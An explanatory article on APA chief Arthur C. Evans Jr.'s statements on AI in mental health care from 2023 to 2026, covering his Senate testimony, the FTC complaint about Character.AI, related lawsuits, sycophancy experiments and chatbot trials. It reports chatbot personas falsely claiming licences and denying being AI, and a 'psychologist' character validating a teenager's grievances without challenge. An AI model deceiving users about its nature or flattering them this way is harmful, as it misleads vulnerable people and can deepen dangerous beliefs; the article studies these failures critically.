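# Arthur C. Evans Jr. on AI in mental health care, 2023 to 2026

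## Evans, the APA and their first statements on AI, 2023 and 2024

Arthur C. Evans Jr. is an American psychologist and the chief executive of the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest organisation of psychologists in the United States. He believes AI tools built on psychological science could bring care to people who now go without. He also considers chatbots that pose as therapists and affirm whatever a user tells them dangerous. He expressed the first view in a statement to the US Senate in November 2023 and began warning about chatbots later.

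Evans joined the APA in 2017 after running Philadelphia's public behavioural health department for more than a decade. Such a department is responsible for the care of people on public insurance, many of whom never reach a private practice, so he had worked on access to care long before he addressed chatbots.

The APA was founded in 1892 and has more than 190,000 members, including clinicians, researchers, teachers and students. As chief executive, Evans runs the organisation and speaks for it, but a 187-member Council of Representatives votes on its policy. SIOP's *APA Conference* (2024), a report from the society for industrial and organisational psychologists, likens the council to the US Congress. Evans also heads APA Services, a companion body that lobbies for psychologists. Many members earn their living by treating patients, and chatbots that people use in place of a therapist compete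 with them. That interest is a reason to check the evidence behind each of the APA's arguments, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Licences, scripts and generated text

Each American state licenses its own psychologists. An applicant must usually have a doctorate, complete a period of supervised practice and pass a national examination. A licensed psychologist must keep patients' disclosures confidential within the limits of the law, obtain informed consent and practise only within areas of competence. In most states the law also requires or permits a psychologist to act when a patient seriously threatens another person. A state board can suspend or revoke the licence of a psychologist who fails in these duties, and a patient can sue. A company that publishes a chatbot has no such licence for a board to suspend or revoke.

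The first widely used mental health chatbots followed scripts. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026), in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*, describe a fixed decision tree in which the user's entry triggers a branch and the program returns the reply its writers placed there. Woebot worked this way, leading users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and test unhelpful thoughts. Wysa, a similar product, used only statements that human therapists had drafted or approved, according to the University of Wolverhampton.

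A clinician can read every line of a script before any patient does, but scripted programs are poor at interpreting what users type. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that a Woebot user with obsessive-compulsive disorder typed the word "suicide". She was afraid that she might one day want to die, which is a known form of the disorder, and the program responded as if she were in immediate danger. Woebot's founder, Alison Darcy, replied that the product was not meant for people with that disorder or as a crisis service.

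A generative chatbot composes each reply from the user's words, the earlier conversation and the developer's instructions. Golden and Aboujaoude say this design makes answers more personal and handles long, emotionally complex messages better than scripted programs, which often failed to understand them. But clinicians can't approve the replies in advance, because each one is written during the conversation. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT work this way, as do many newer chatbots built for mental health. Some products now combine scripted and generative methods. Golden and Aboujaoude report that Wysa, for example, has added generative AI within a rule-based framework.

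Woebot did not make that change in time. It had launched on Facebook Messenger in 2017, and in 2021 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices, gave a related product for postpartum depression its "breakthrough" designation, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025). That status speeds up a review but is not a clearance. The company retired the app on 30 June 2025. Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025) that Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements, and that the agency had given developers no guidance on testing products that use large language models. Nine people stayed on to build something that would not need the FDA's approval. Darcy's explanation is the founder's own account. Golden and Aboujaoude add a compatible explanation, that the market had come to prefer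 generative systems.

People turn to both kinds of chatbot partly because therapists are scarce. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* attributes the use of chatbots for self-help to a shortage of psychotherapy providers. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) also cites loneliness and a payment system that gives providers little reason to accept insurance.

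Estimates of how many people use chatbots this way depend heavily on whom researchers survey. Golden and Aboujaoude cite a non-random online survey of 499 American adults who said they had a mental health condition, 48.7% of whom had used tools like ChatGPT for help with it. A more reliable, nationally representative survey from late 2025 found that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Most of them had told nobody, which suggests that people use chatbots for privacy as well as for price and availability. If so, more therapists would reduce this use but not end it.

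### The statement to the Senate, November 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, argued that ordinary committee hearings could not keep up with AI. That autumn he and three other senators, who called themselves the Senate AI Working Group, hosted nine private "AI Insight Forums" to help senators better understand the policy choices. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists Evans among the sixteen participants in the sixth forum, on privacy and liability, which met on 8 November 2023. The heads of the Mozilla Foundation, the Consumer Technology Association and the dating company Match Group also attended.

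*Written Testimony of Arthur C. Evans Jr., PhD* (Evans, 2023), which has the same date, goes well beyond the forum's theme. It covers work, health care, education and general standards for AI, and about one of its five pages is on mental health care. Evans wrote almost throughout in the APA's name ("APA supports", "APA encourages"), so the testimony records the organisation's position as much as his own.

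Evans argues that because people build AI and bring it into human systems, a psychological understanding of people should be central to decisions about it. This argument is weak on its own, since economists and sociologists could use the same premise to argue for their own fields. It is stronger where Evans names particular skills. Psychologists know how to draw representative samples, which helps in finding and correcting skewed training data. They also study how people respond to machines that behave like humans. The APA and two educational bodies maintain the professional standards for psychological and educational tests, and Evans thought these standards should also govern AI tools that assess people, for instance in university admissions.

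The benefits he expected in health care were wide-ranging:

- more precise diagnosis and more individual treatment
- less paperwork for clinicians, and support for their decisions
- earlier detection of mental health problems
- treatment that could reach "a much broader segment of the population" than has access now

The last of these is the claim about access that Evans still makes. From the start, he said that developers would have to design the tools appropriately and that someone would have to evaluate them. He also wrote that the country must keep expanding its mental health workforce, so he was not proposing to replace therapists with software. He asked the Senate to help such tools spread, which a purely protective trade body would be unlikely to do, and this counts somewhat against reading the testimony as a defence of members' incomes. However, nearly every safeguard he proposed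 would create work for psychologists.

Evans mentions chatbots by name twice in the health care pages. He asks that users of apps and chatbots learn what happens to their data, and he gives "therapeutic chatbots" as an example of tools that already show promise. For the second point he cites a 2019 article on the ethics of AI in psychiatry and psychotherapy. The article came out three years before ChatGPT, so it could not have covered the generative systems that people were using by the time Evans wrote.

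He put bias first among the risks. Algorithms can absorb prejudice from their training data and worsen existing disparities. He wrote that there was evidence of AI keeping Black patients from adequate mental health care, and cited a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues. That study found racial bias in an algorithm that selected patients for extra help with complex health needs of all kinds. It is good evidence about American health care in general, but its bearing on mental health care is indirect.

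Evans next addressed privacy. He wanted users to know what data a tool collects, who can see it and what happens to it after they stop using the tool. He then called for developers to be more open about how they build their tools, with "rigorous testing" to establish that the tools work and to limit unintended harm. Across the field, he wanted AI used only where it is safest and most effective.

Outside health care, Evans focused on workers and adolescents. In a survey by the APA and the Harris Poll, 51% of workers who worried about AI said their job harmed their mental health, compared with 29% of those who did not worry. Evans took this as a sign that worry about AI affects workers' security and satisfaction. The figures would look the same if people in bad jobs worried more about everything, including AI. Citing developmental research, he argued that companies should adapt tools made for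 adults before offering them to adolescents, and that adolescents should be taught digital literacy before they use AI.

Most of Evans's requests to Congress were broad. He wanted a federal counterpart to the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, and more research through the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. He thought the White House science office and its advisory committee were well placed to write policy across the government. He also asked Congress to set money aside for workers displaced by AI and to do more to prevent the exploitation of low-paid workers abroad who prepare training data. He wanted researchers outside the AI companies to be able to study anonymised data from AI tools.

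Evans also made a much more specific request. He encouraged the FDA and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which run the main public insurance programmes, to keep working together on a route by which AI tools for mental health could gain approval and then payment. He warned that the technology would never reach many people without such a route. Woebot's closure nineteen months later closely fits the part of his warning about approval. Woebot was a scripted product with years of use behind it, and its founder gave up because seeking FDA clearance cost too much. But general-purpose chatbots, whose makers make no claim to treat any condition and so need no clearance, reached hundreds of millions of people in the same period, the opposite of what Evans had predicted for tools without a regulatory route.

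The testimony already includes two of the APA's later demands, for evidence and for human oversight. Evans called for testing before and after release. His call for human oversight was looser than the later demand. The first of his eight standards was that AI should be "human-centric", with people central to its development, deployment and evaluation. In later arguments about therapy, "human oversight" came to mean requiring a qualified clinician to review what a particular chatbot tells a particular patient.

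Evans did not discuss chatbots that pose as therapists, personas (the characters that a chatbot plays), or sycophancy (the tendency of a chatbot to agree with and flatter its user). His closest comment was a complaint that people often don't know when they are dealing with AI, which is a different problem. Someone who talks to a chatbot "psychologist" may know that it is software and still believe that it has a professional's training. Schumer came closer to these issues in his opening remarks that day. According to Miller, he warned that AI could become a tool of emotional manipulation and might replace friends and other important relationships.

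### The APA's policy of August 2024

The APA's publications of early 2024 kept the hopeful tone. A January article for psychologists, which survives in a copy as Prevención Integral's *What psychologists need to know about the evolution of generative AI* (2024), opens by saying that the technology is "here to stay". It says psychologists can use generative AI to ease their own work and are increasingly leading efforts to bring behavioural insight into its design.

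The council discussed AI in February 2024. A work group then drafted a statement, according to *APA Council Meeting*, a report by the representatives of the American Psychology-Law Society (AP-LS). The council accepted some wording changes and adopted the statement at its meeting of 5 to 7 August. Goecke-Watson, who represented Minnesota's psychologists there, gives the vote as 156 to 2 with one abstention. The council was more divided on a call for a ceasefire in Gaza, which passed by 106 to 52 at the same meeting. AP-LS mentions Evans only as having given the council an update, and SIOP says that several of its own members helped develop the policy, so it is safer to treat the statement as the APA's than as his.

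The policy assigns psychology three areas of work: shaping AI's effect on society, using AI to promote health and well-being, and upholding ethics and privacy. It commits the APA to "identifying, mitigating, and eliminating harmful impacts of AI" while making sure that everyone can benefit from the technology. Evans had told the Senate that AI should be used only where it is safest and most effective, and regulators could at least use that rule to decide which uses to refuse. The council committed the APA to both aims in full but gave no guidance for cases where they conflict, such as a chatbot that comforts many lonely people and harms a few. The vote may have been nearly unanimous partly because such general wording is easy to support.

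Two months later, the APA published more practical advice in a guide to evaluating AI tools. Alliant's *Helpful Links Regarding the Use of AI*, a university reading list, dates the guide to 15 October 2024. Golden and Aboujaoude describe an APA checklist that appears to belong with it. Under the checklist, a psychologist considering a clinical or administrative tool should ask whether clinicians contributed to it, what clinical evidence supports it, how it handles personal data and how patients will give informed consent. These questions give practices a concrete way to apply Evans's general calls for testing and privacy, but they are meant for a psychologist who is choosing a tool. Someone who opens a chatbot at home and finds a character calling itself a therapist has nobody to go through the checklist for them, and the APA went to the Federal Trade Commission on behalf of those users.

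## The warning to the Federal Trade Commission about chatbots posing as therapists

In December 2024 Evans wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against deceptive business practices, and urged it to investigate chatbots that pose as mental health professionals. His main example was Character.AI, an app on which users chat with fictional characters that they or other users have created. Two lawsuits by parents of teenagers who had used the app prompted the letter, as Harrison Dupré reports in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*. An FTC spokesperson confirmed that at least one commissioner had received the letter, according to Creative Collaboration's *Certain AI chatbots may endanger teens, says American Psychological Association* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site Mashable. In February 2025 Evans repeated the warning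 to an FTC panel.

In the passages that Harris (2025) quotes, Evans repeated the hope he had expressed to the Senate that responsible use of these tools, alongside licensed psychologists and other providers, could help more people get care. But he wrote that the technology "in certain applications" was "endangering many already vulnerable individuals", and he feared it would deepen a mental health crisis that the pandemic had already made worse. He also objected that the apps had no FDA clearance, were not covered by the federal health privacy law (HIPAA), and did not have to show evidence that they were safe or worked. Much the same is true of ordinary wellness apps, so those gaps alone don't explain why he singled out Character.AI. His case against it is that its characters deceive people about what they are and validate users when a clinician would challenge them.

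### The two lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide at 14 after months of using companion chatbots. Garcia said he had talked to a character that falsely claimed to have been a licensed therapist since 1999. But Harrison Dupré's account of the case centres on a different character, with which the boy had developed a romantic and sexual relationship. Even if everything in the suit is true, it would be hard to say how much the therapist character contributed to his death.

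Two families filed the second suit in Texas that December. One of the teenagers, whom the court papers call J.F., was a 17-year-old with autism. His parents say he became hostile and violent towards them when they limited his screen time, and that he was confiding in a fictional psychologist during this period. The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), reprinting a New York Times report, says the character's picture showed a sympathetic, middle-aged blond woman in an airy office.

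These are the parents' allegations. The wording of J.F.'s chat is better supported than the rest because the complaint reproduces a screenshot of it, but the screenshot can't show that the chat caused his behaviour. In August 2026, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) still described the claims in suits over chatbots and suicide as "unadjudicated allegations" in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, meaning that no court had ruled on them.

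### Characters that claim a licence

Evans argued that chatbots that pose as humans and licensed professionals "fit squarely within the mission of the FTC". He pointed out that Texas could use its existing law against a person who did the same. Vaile Wright, senior director of health care innovation at the American Psychological Association (APA), told Mashable that "psychologist" is a legally protected title and that the protection should extend to software. The APA acknowledged in its 2025 advisory that most states don't regulate the word "therapist", so a character's claim to be licensed or human is easier to challenge than a user's choice to name it "therapist".

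The FTC had a recent precedent in DoNotPay, a company that had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". In February 2025 the FTC fined DoNotPay and barred it from repeating the claim. But DoNotPay wrote its own advertising. On Character.AI, a user invents the psychologist and the model generates the credentials in conversation, so Character.AI can say it never made the claim.

In response to the letter, a Character.AI spokesperson said that every chat has a disclaimer that characters are not real people and that what they say "should be treated as fiction". For characters with words such as "psychologist", "therapist" or "doctor" in their names, the company had added a warning not to rely on them for professional advice.

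Harrison Dupré, who writes for the news site Futurism, tried one of the app's popular therapist characters, whose profile showed more than a million chats. The character claimed to have a licence and a Harvard degree. When Dupré asked whether it was a real person, it replied "Haha yes a human", and it also denied being an AI running on Character.AI. This test of one character on one day doesn't show how many users believe such answers, but it does expose a weakness in the company's defence. A user who begins to wonder whether the character is human will probably ask it directly and get a false answer in the conversation, while the true answer is in a standing notice that the user has seen many times.

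Meetali Jain, a lawyer for the families in both suits, similarly argued that when the substance of a conversation contradicts the disclaimer, even people who are not especially vulnerable find it hard to know "who's telling the truth". Jain has an interest in the outcome, but Wright, who is not involved in the suits, also saw a contradiction between terms of service that disclaim mental health care and characters that advertise training in it. Neither cited a test of whether disclaimers work.

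The company's changes after the first lawsuit were mostly of this kind. It rewrote the general disclaimer, added the professional one and set up a pop-up that directs users to a suicide prevention line when they mention suicide or self-harm. It also announced parental controls in December 2024 and was still planning to introduce them two months later. It kept the therapist characters, and in June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America (2025) complained to regulators that characters on Character.AI and on Meta's service were still claiming specific licences and promising users confidentiality that did not exist. According to 404 Media, the complaint cited the companies' terms, which allow them to train AI systems on what users type and to target advertising with it. That September the FTC opened a broader inquiry into companion chatbots and minors, as Ortutay reported in *FTC launches inquiry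 into the great teenage chatbot companion problem* (2025).

Therapist characters were still easy to find in January 2026, when U.S. PIRG Education Fund and Consumer Federation of America published *No license required* (2026). The groups tested five of them on Character.AI. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals, according to Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026), and a tester described "excessive flattery" of a user who raised mental health concerns. Five characters chosen by campaigners are too few to show what is typical of the app, but they do show that the problem remained after a year of disclaimers.

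### Where a clinician would challenge

Evans also criticized the chatbots' behavior, which better labels would not change. He told the FTC panel that the chatbots in the two cases had encouraged the boys' beliefs instead of challenging them, even when the beliefs became dangerous. He called the underlying algorithms "antithetical to what a trained clinician would do".

J.F.'s exchange is the clearest example. He asked the "psychologist" what it thought of the conflict with his parents, and it replied, "It's like your entire childhood has been robbed from you". It then listed experiences and memories he had supposedly missed and asked whether he felt it was too late to get them back.

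The reply accepts J.F.'s side of the story and includes no question about what happened. It also turns a dispute about screen time into the loss of a childhood. The closing question is open and about his feelings, like one a therapist might ask, but it invites him to conclude that the damage is permanent. A clinician might well have started with his anger too, but would then have wanted to know what worried his parents and whether anyone at home was in danger.

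Evans said that a human therapist who gave such answers could lose a licence or face civil or criminal liability. That seems too strong for this one reply, but more plausible for a therapist who spent weeks giving such answers to a teenager who was becoming violent.

"Antithetical" is also too strong as a general description, because therapists validate people all the time. In its advisory, the APA said more carefully that clinicians learn to adjust between supporting and challenging patients according to what serves them. On that account, a sycophantic chatbot supports every user, even those who need to be challenged. This conflicts most with clinical practice when treatment depends on withholding what the patient asks for. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often seek reassurance repeatedly, and each reassurance can feed the compulsion. A therapist tries to break that cycle, whereas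 a sycophantic chatbot can sustain it by giving reassurance at any hour.

### How approval produces agreement

A chatbot can learn to flatter users without being programmed to. Developers commonly refine a language model by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which is better. They train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot so that the second model scores its replies higher. If people even slightly prefer replies that agree with them, agreement earns a higher score, and the adjustment makes the chatbot more likely to agree with users on every topic. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of research on delusions linked to AI, treats this as a hypothesis about the cause of sycophancy.

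Commercial pressure can also encourage sycophancy after a chatbot's release. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that developers have little reason to curb sycophancy when it brings users back, and that users' positive feedback can strengthen it. In its advisory, the APA compared chatbots to the endless scroll of social media and blamed the "core architecture" of many language models. The architecture is probably not to blame, because the same model can flatter or argue depending on how a company trains and instructs it, which has let researchers compare the two.

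This process may not explain what J.F. read. Character.AI's characters also play the part their creators describe, and a character written as a warm confidante may side with the user because that fits the role. Evans, like any outsider, had to judge the algorithms by their output.

### Experiments on sycophantic chatbots

Cheng and colleagues first measured how common the habit is by putting thousands of questions about personal conduct to 11 leading models and counting how often each one explicitly endorsed what the user had done. In the version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published in Science, the models did so 49% more often than humans. One set of questions came from 2,000 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on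 average. The human standard for these posts is the opinion of Reddit users, and the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers then had 800 participants each discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot was modified to be sycophantic for some participants and not for others. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Another experiment, in which 804 people read scenarios, produced larger effects in the same direction.

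The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's perspective. J.F.'s "psychologist" likewise offered no view of his parents' reasons. But the researchers deliberately chose minor conflicts in which nobody's mental health was at stake, and they measured people's intentions shortly after one conversation.

The APA's advisory makes a different claim, that sycophantic chatbots can increase "attitude extremity and overconfidence", and cites two papers for it. Only one of them, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), measured this, in three experiments with 3,285 people in all. The other, by Sharma and colleagues, is about why language models become sycophantic.

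Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes experiments on how chatbots that affirm people's views affect them. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and others with a version with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment used a newer model and covered abortion, immigration and health care, and the third added models from two other companies. People came away from the affirming chatbots with more extreme views and more certainty, and they rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They considered these chatbots unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased.

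The third experiment complicates Evans's charge. Rathje and colleagues tested chatbots that supplied facts separately from chatbots that only validated or only disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the hardening in people's attitudes, while validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. If the same holds in therapy-like conversations, the warm tone that clinicians complain about keeps people talking, and the greater danger is what the chatbot leaves out. But it may well not hold, because political arguments are very different from a teenager's account of life at home.

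In the live conversations, these effects came from chatbots that the researchers had modified or instructed to be sycophantic. Ordinary chatbots may have nearly as strong an effect, since Cheng and colleagues checked that theirs endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), one group of 105 people used a GPT model with its default behaviour while they tried to work out the rule behind a set of numbers. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points on average between the first round and the third, a small effect. The proposed explanation is that a sycophantic assistant can raise confidence without saying anything false, because it picks examples that fit the user's guess and the user never sees one that would refute it.

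There is much less experimental evidence for the most serious outcome, a spiral into delusion. The APA cites *Technological folie à deux* for the claim that a sycophantic chatbot can trap a user in a worsening cycle. That paper reports simulated conversations between a chatbot and a language model playing the user. They begin with the user suspecting that their team deliberately did not invite them to lunch, and both sides become more paranoid as the chat goes on, according to scores from another language model. The simulation makes the cycle plausible, but no patients took part.

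### How often people come to harm

Diel and colleagues searched the literature for every kind of mental health harm from chatbots built on language models and kept 119 of 3,137 articles, 32 of which were conceptual papers with no data of their own. Only seven articles were about psychosis, and those were largely hypothetical. More studies examined emotional dependence, but they mostly found correlations, which would also appear if unhappy people used chatbots more. Diel and colleagues describe press reports and lawsuits as neither representative of the population nor proof of cause. Such reports can't be used to calculate a rate of harm, and Evans did not offer one when he told the FTC panel that "more and more people are going to be harmed".

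The available numbers measure other things. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users, more than a million people, show signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts or delusions, but many of them may have been ill before they started using it. Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania* describes a more relevant study, in which researchers reviewed the health records of more than 54,000 patients and found dozens of cases where chatbot use appeared to have made symptoms worse. The true figure could be much higher, because chatbot use appears in a record only if the patient brought it up and someone wrote it down.

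John Torous, a psychiatrist who treats psychosis and a co-author of the review, told Boles (2026) in *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. Torous is not an apologist for the companies. He read the APA's letter for Mashable in January 2025 and backed its complaint about misleading marketing. His experience suggests that severe cases are uncommon among the patients he sees. It is weaker evidence about people who never reach a clinic, the group Evans was most worried about.

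### ChatGPT's replies against those of therapists

The best-known evidence on the other side appeared in the same month as Evans's presentation. For *When ELIZA meets therapists*, Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 short scenarios about couples in therapy and collected replies from 13 experienced therapists and from ChatGPT. In one scenario, a partner dismisses the other's depression (Fortune, 2025). The researchers showed replies to 830 people, who on the whole rated ChatGPT's higher and described them as more "empathic", "connecting" and "culturally competent".

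The participants also guessed whether a therapist or ChatGPT had written each reply. According to The Decoder, they correctly identified 56.1% of the therapists' replies and 51.2% of ChatGPT's, which is little better than chance. This supports Evans's point about deception. He had told the FTC panel that ten years earlier it would have been obvious to people that they were talking to a machine, but that it no longer was.

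The study provides little evidence on whether a chatbot will challenge a user. The raters were members of the public reading single replies to fictional couples, and Hatch and colleagues list the lack of a therapeutic context among the limitations. Nobody in the scenarios could answer back, press for agreement or return the next night. The larger problem is that the study relies on ratings. Cheng and colleagues found that people rate replies that flatter them more highly, so a lay reader's high rating can't separate good therapy from agreeable writing. That objection has less force here than it would with a single client, because the raters had no stake in the quarrel and a reply that simply sided with one partner would have failed the other. The result is decent evidence that ChatGPT can write a tactful opening response to a couple.

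Hatch, a psychologist who owns a therapy business, reaches a conclusion close to Evans's. He thinks chatbots still need human supervision to conduct therapy, but he warns against regulation that would hold the field back, since he can see at most 40 people a week. Chatbots do worse when researchers compare their replies with clinical standards instead of readers' preferences. The vignette studies that Diel and colleagues reviewed found chatbots' responses to mental health queries inappropriate.

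## What the APA asked of companies and lawmakers in 2025

Evans told the FTC panel in February 2025 that a human therapist who gave the chatbots' answers could lose their licence or face civil or criminal liability. A chatbot persona has no licence and can't be tried, so his point concerned accountability as well as quality. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025) reports that he also feared people would come to misunderstand what good psychological care is. In a statement released by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, he said companies were responsible for not marketing chatbots as equivalent to trained health professionals and not letting the chatbots present themselves that way. He supported Mullin's CHATBOT Act, which he praised for "bringing some accountability to this practice".

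The comparison is right about licences but too simple about the courts. Megan Garcia's amended complaint against Character.AI included claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel Lawsuits Allege AI Chatbots Encouraged Minors' Suicides, Mental Health Trauma*. So a family can sue over a persona, but its case is harder to make than a patient's case against a therapist. The patient can rely on an established standard of care, and a licensing board can discipline the therapist even if the patient was not harmed. Garcia would have had to show that the product was defective or the company careless, and that this caused her son's death. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle her suit and those of other families, so no jury decided whether she could.

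A closer human parallel is someone who practises without a licence. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) can fine such a person up to $5,000, and a court can order them to stop. Pennsylvania has now tried this approach on a chatbot, suing Character.AI's operator for the unlawful practice of medicine. The law firm Hooper Lundy describes the suit as the first such action by state regulators against a chatbot developer. A character called Emilie had told state investigators that it was a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania and the United Kingdom. The investigators found that the licence number it gave was invalid, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center reports that Emilie had roughly 45,500 user interactions by mid-April 2026.

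Character.AI repeated its defence that the characters are fiction and every chat has a disclaimer. Alston & Bird doubt that this will be enough against such specific claims, but they think it is unsettled how far a company is responsible for characters that users create. If Pennsylvania wins, the company will be held responsible for a persona under the same law that applies to a human impostor, and Evans's contrast will be much weaker.

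Vaile Wright testified for the American Psychological Association before a U.S. House health subcommittee on 3 September 2025. Wright asked for "clear accountability frameworks" for harm from inaccurate or inappropriate AI advice, but did not say who should pay or what proof would be required. Wright also called for independent checks on health claims and a permanent notice that the user is talking to AI. Another APA advisory of 2025, on AI and adolescents, states that systems designed for adults may not suit adolescents. Wright drew on it in asking for age-appropriate safeguards, limits on harmful or inaccurate health content, and strong protection for adolescents' data.

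### The health advisory of November 2025

The American Psychological Association set out its demands most fully in a health advisory in November 2025. Fifteen experts sat on the advisory panel, and Wright was one of three staff leads. Evans was not among them, so the details reflect the organisation's position and not necessarily his own.

The advisory sorts consumer products into three classes, mainly by what their makers claim:

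- General-purpose chatbots make no claim to address mental health, though people use them for it. The APA puts both ChatGPT and Character.AI here.
- Wellness apps that use generative AI address stress or emotional well-being but make no medical claim.
- Wellness apps without AI include mindfulness programs and symptom trackers.

Its scope excludes products that the FDA regulates and tools that only clinicians use. Its classification is rough in places. The APA's example of a well-founded app in the second class is Woebot, which followed scripts and had shut down more than four months earlier.

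The APA says that none of the three classes should replace a qualified professional, but that some may be suitable as an adjunct to "an ongoing therapeutic relationship". Its reason is that researchers do not agree that these products have the abilities care requires, such as understanding a user's history, reading non-verbal cues and assessing risk. It gives the example of a socially anxious patient who rehearses introductions with a chatbot and then tries them on people. It advises clinicians to ask patients which tools they use and go over the advice they received. The advisory refers clinicians to the APA's separate ethical guidance for their own use of AI.

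Most of the other demands fall on developers and lawmakers.

| Demand | Who must act |
|---|---|
| Clear and persistent notice that the user is talking to AI | Developers |
| No chatbot may pose as a licensed professional | Developers, backed by a law |
| Independent audits of safety, effectiveness, bias and data security before release | Developers of models intended for wellness or mental health support |
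| Continuing human review of a representative sample of conversations | Developers, as best practice |
| Tested crisis protocols that lead to human help, such as the 988 crisis line | Developers |
| Evidence standards for each class of product, whatever its intended use | Policymakers, above all federal |
| An end to the gaps in FDA oversight, possibly through a new or inter-agency approach | Policymakers, above all federal |
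| The most protective privacy settings by default, and a ban on selling users' health data | Policymakers |

The APA's demand for audits leaves a large gap because it covers only models "intended for" wellness or mental health support, and OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is intended for neither. By the APA's own account, general-purpose chatbots are the class with the least evidence behind them. In the advisory, the APA criticises regulators for relying on a product's stated intent when people use it for something else, but its own audit rule also relies on stated intent. The APA also asks lawmakers for standards that apply "regardless of intent", which would close the gap if enacted.

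The APA also says developers should limit a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuous relationship with it. This could make the chatbot less absorbing, but also less helpful. For example, if it has no record of a user's panic attack last week, it can't ask whether the breathing exercise worked.

### The standard of evidence, applied to trials

The APA considers randomised trials necessary. In these trials, chance decides who gets the treatment and who goes into the comparison group, so any later difference between the groups is likely to come from the treatment. In early studies, the APA accepts comparing a tool with no treatment. Once the tool appears to work and do no harm, the APA says researchers should compare it with treatments already supported by evidence and follow people long enough to see whether the benefit lasts.

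The comparison group matters because people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so a chatbot can produce better results merely by giving people attention and hope. John Torous told FDA advisers in November 2025 that much of the research showed only that "compared to nothing, people who use the thing for two days felt better", Law360 reported. He suggested a comparison with a bot that chats about the weather.

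The best-known trial of a generative therapy chatbot had this weakness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, reports a test of Therabot, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Therabot was given to 106 of them, and the other 104 went on a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using it without prompts for four more.

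After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot's users and by 2.6 among people on the waiting list, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The scale runs from 0 to 27, and researchers consider a five-point drop large enough for patients to notice. Anxiety and concern about weight also improved more with Therabot, and the gains persisted at eight weeks. But participants knew which group they were in, and about 27% were already receiving some treatment. Therabot therefore meets the APA's standard for an early trial but falls short on comparison and follow-up. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person therapy.

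Staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one that gave medical advice. This was much closer oversight than the APA proposed, which was to review a sample. Participants sent about 26,000 messages. If staff had read one reply in every hundred, they would probably have missed all 13 that needed correcting. Sampling can reveal common faults but is a poor way to catch rare and dangerous ones, so crisis protocols are needed for those.

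A larger trial in 2026 came closer to the standard. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, group therapy led by a psychologist, or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users scored about two points lower for anxiety than either other group, on a scale that runs to 21. They were also less depressed than students on the waiting list. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ. Most of the differences persisted three months later. ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) reports no serious adverse events.

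The group averages make the result less impressive. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), reports them for what seems to be the same trial, with 977 students. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups, so more than half of the gap came from the other students getting worse. Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so Kai beat a treatment that wasn't working for that symptom. The therapy sessions had around 20 people each, which is crowded for therapy. Only 64% of the students completed the three-month follow-up.

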